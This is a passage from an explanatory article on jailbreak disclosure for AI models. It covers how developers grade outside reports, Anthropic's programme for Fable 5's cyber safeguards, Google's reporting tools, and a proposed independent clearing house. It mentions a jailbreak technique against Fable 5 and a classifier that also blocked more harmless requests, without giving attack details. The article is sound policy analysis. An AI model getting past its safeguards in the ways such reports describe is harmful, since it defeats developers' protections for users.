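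The third is that developers grade the reports themselves, often with unpublished rules. A company that publicises how well its model resisted attack has a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many developers, but he finds that they still dispute the severity of its reports, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. This resembles the weak follow-up inside some companies, except that an outsider can't see whether anybody fixed the problem.

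Anthropic's programme for Fable 5's cyber safeguards, launched after the suspension, shows that a company can do better. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, warn other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. It doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is much more open about hacking than about weapons. Another possible reason is that a leaked weapons jailbreak could do harm that fixing the model wouldn't undo, but they don't think this justifies permanently banning discussion of one.

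### The case for keeping quiet

Google has said that it doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One lets a user give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, and another is a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither guarantees a response or has a place to explain how a jailbreak works.

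They also reject Google's reason, saying that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports both sides. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to develop a classifier for Amazon's technique, but the classifier blocked more harmless requests, and Anthropic expected to keep refining it. Google may be right that a lasting fix takes years, but that doesn't justify giving a researcher with an urgent report only a thumbs-down button.

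A better argument for secrecy is that attackers can immediately use a jailbreak published before the developer has dealt with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that confidentiality agreements reduce this danger. The risk may also last longer than it does with ordinary software, because a repaired model may still fail against a variation. The original technique may work on other companies' models too. Anthropic's scale reflects the value of secrecy by scoring a technique zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

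But permanent secrecy has drawbacks that the scale doesn't measure. Users and governments can't find out how often a model fails or how quickly its developer responds. Some researchers won't agree to secrecy, and they may publish the jailbreak or sell it instead. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell on the black market.

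Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise. Agreements would still cover the full prompts and the harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay. They could also tell governments and other affected developers. The dangerous details would stay private for as long as necessary, but the developer would no longer control whether anyone learns that the jailbreak existed. However, even a general description may give a skilled attacker a useful hint.

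### A clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their grading rules, let an independent expert hear appeals, keep reporting channels open all year and share data about jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement that lets members exchange this information, and they want the public to know how much members use it.

In the longer term, they would give much of this work to an independent clearing house. It would:

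1. check who the researchers are and accept their reports throughout the year;
2. grade every report by the same published rules, with help from outside specialists;
3. warn all affected developers and the relevant parts of government at the same time, then allow a limited period for repairs;
4. pay and credit the researcher, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

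Barton-Cooper and Gleave take as their model the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, which has handled reports of ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, academics at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the Center's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as an early project that depends on developers choosing to take part.

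With a clearing house, Anthropic and the government would have received Amazon's report together, so nobody could have argued about when the company learned the details. An outside grader could also have tested the weaker models before the controls took effect, although testing takes longer than the day or so between Amazon's call and the suspension. The proposal would not have stopped the government from acting first.

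Developers would help to write the grading rules and pay for the bounties, so the clearing house would need protection from its own funders. It would also need protection from thieves, because a collection of working jailbreaks for every leading model, many still unrepaired, would be worth far more to an attacker than any single one. The planned identity checks on researchers would keep out some dishonest applicants, but a thief could try to steal the reports without applying.
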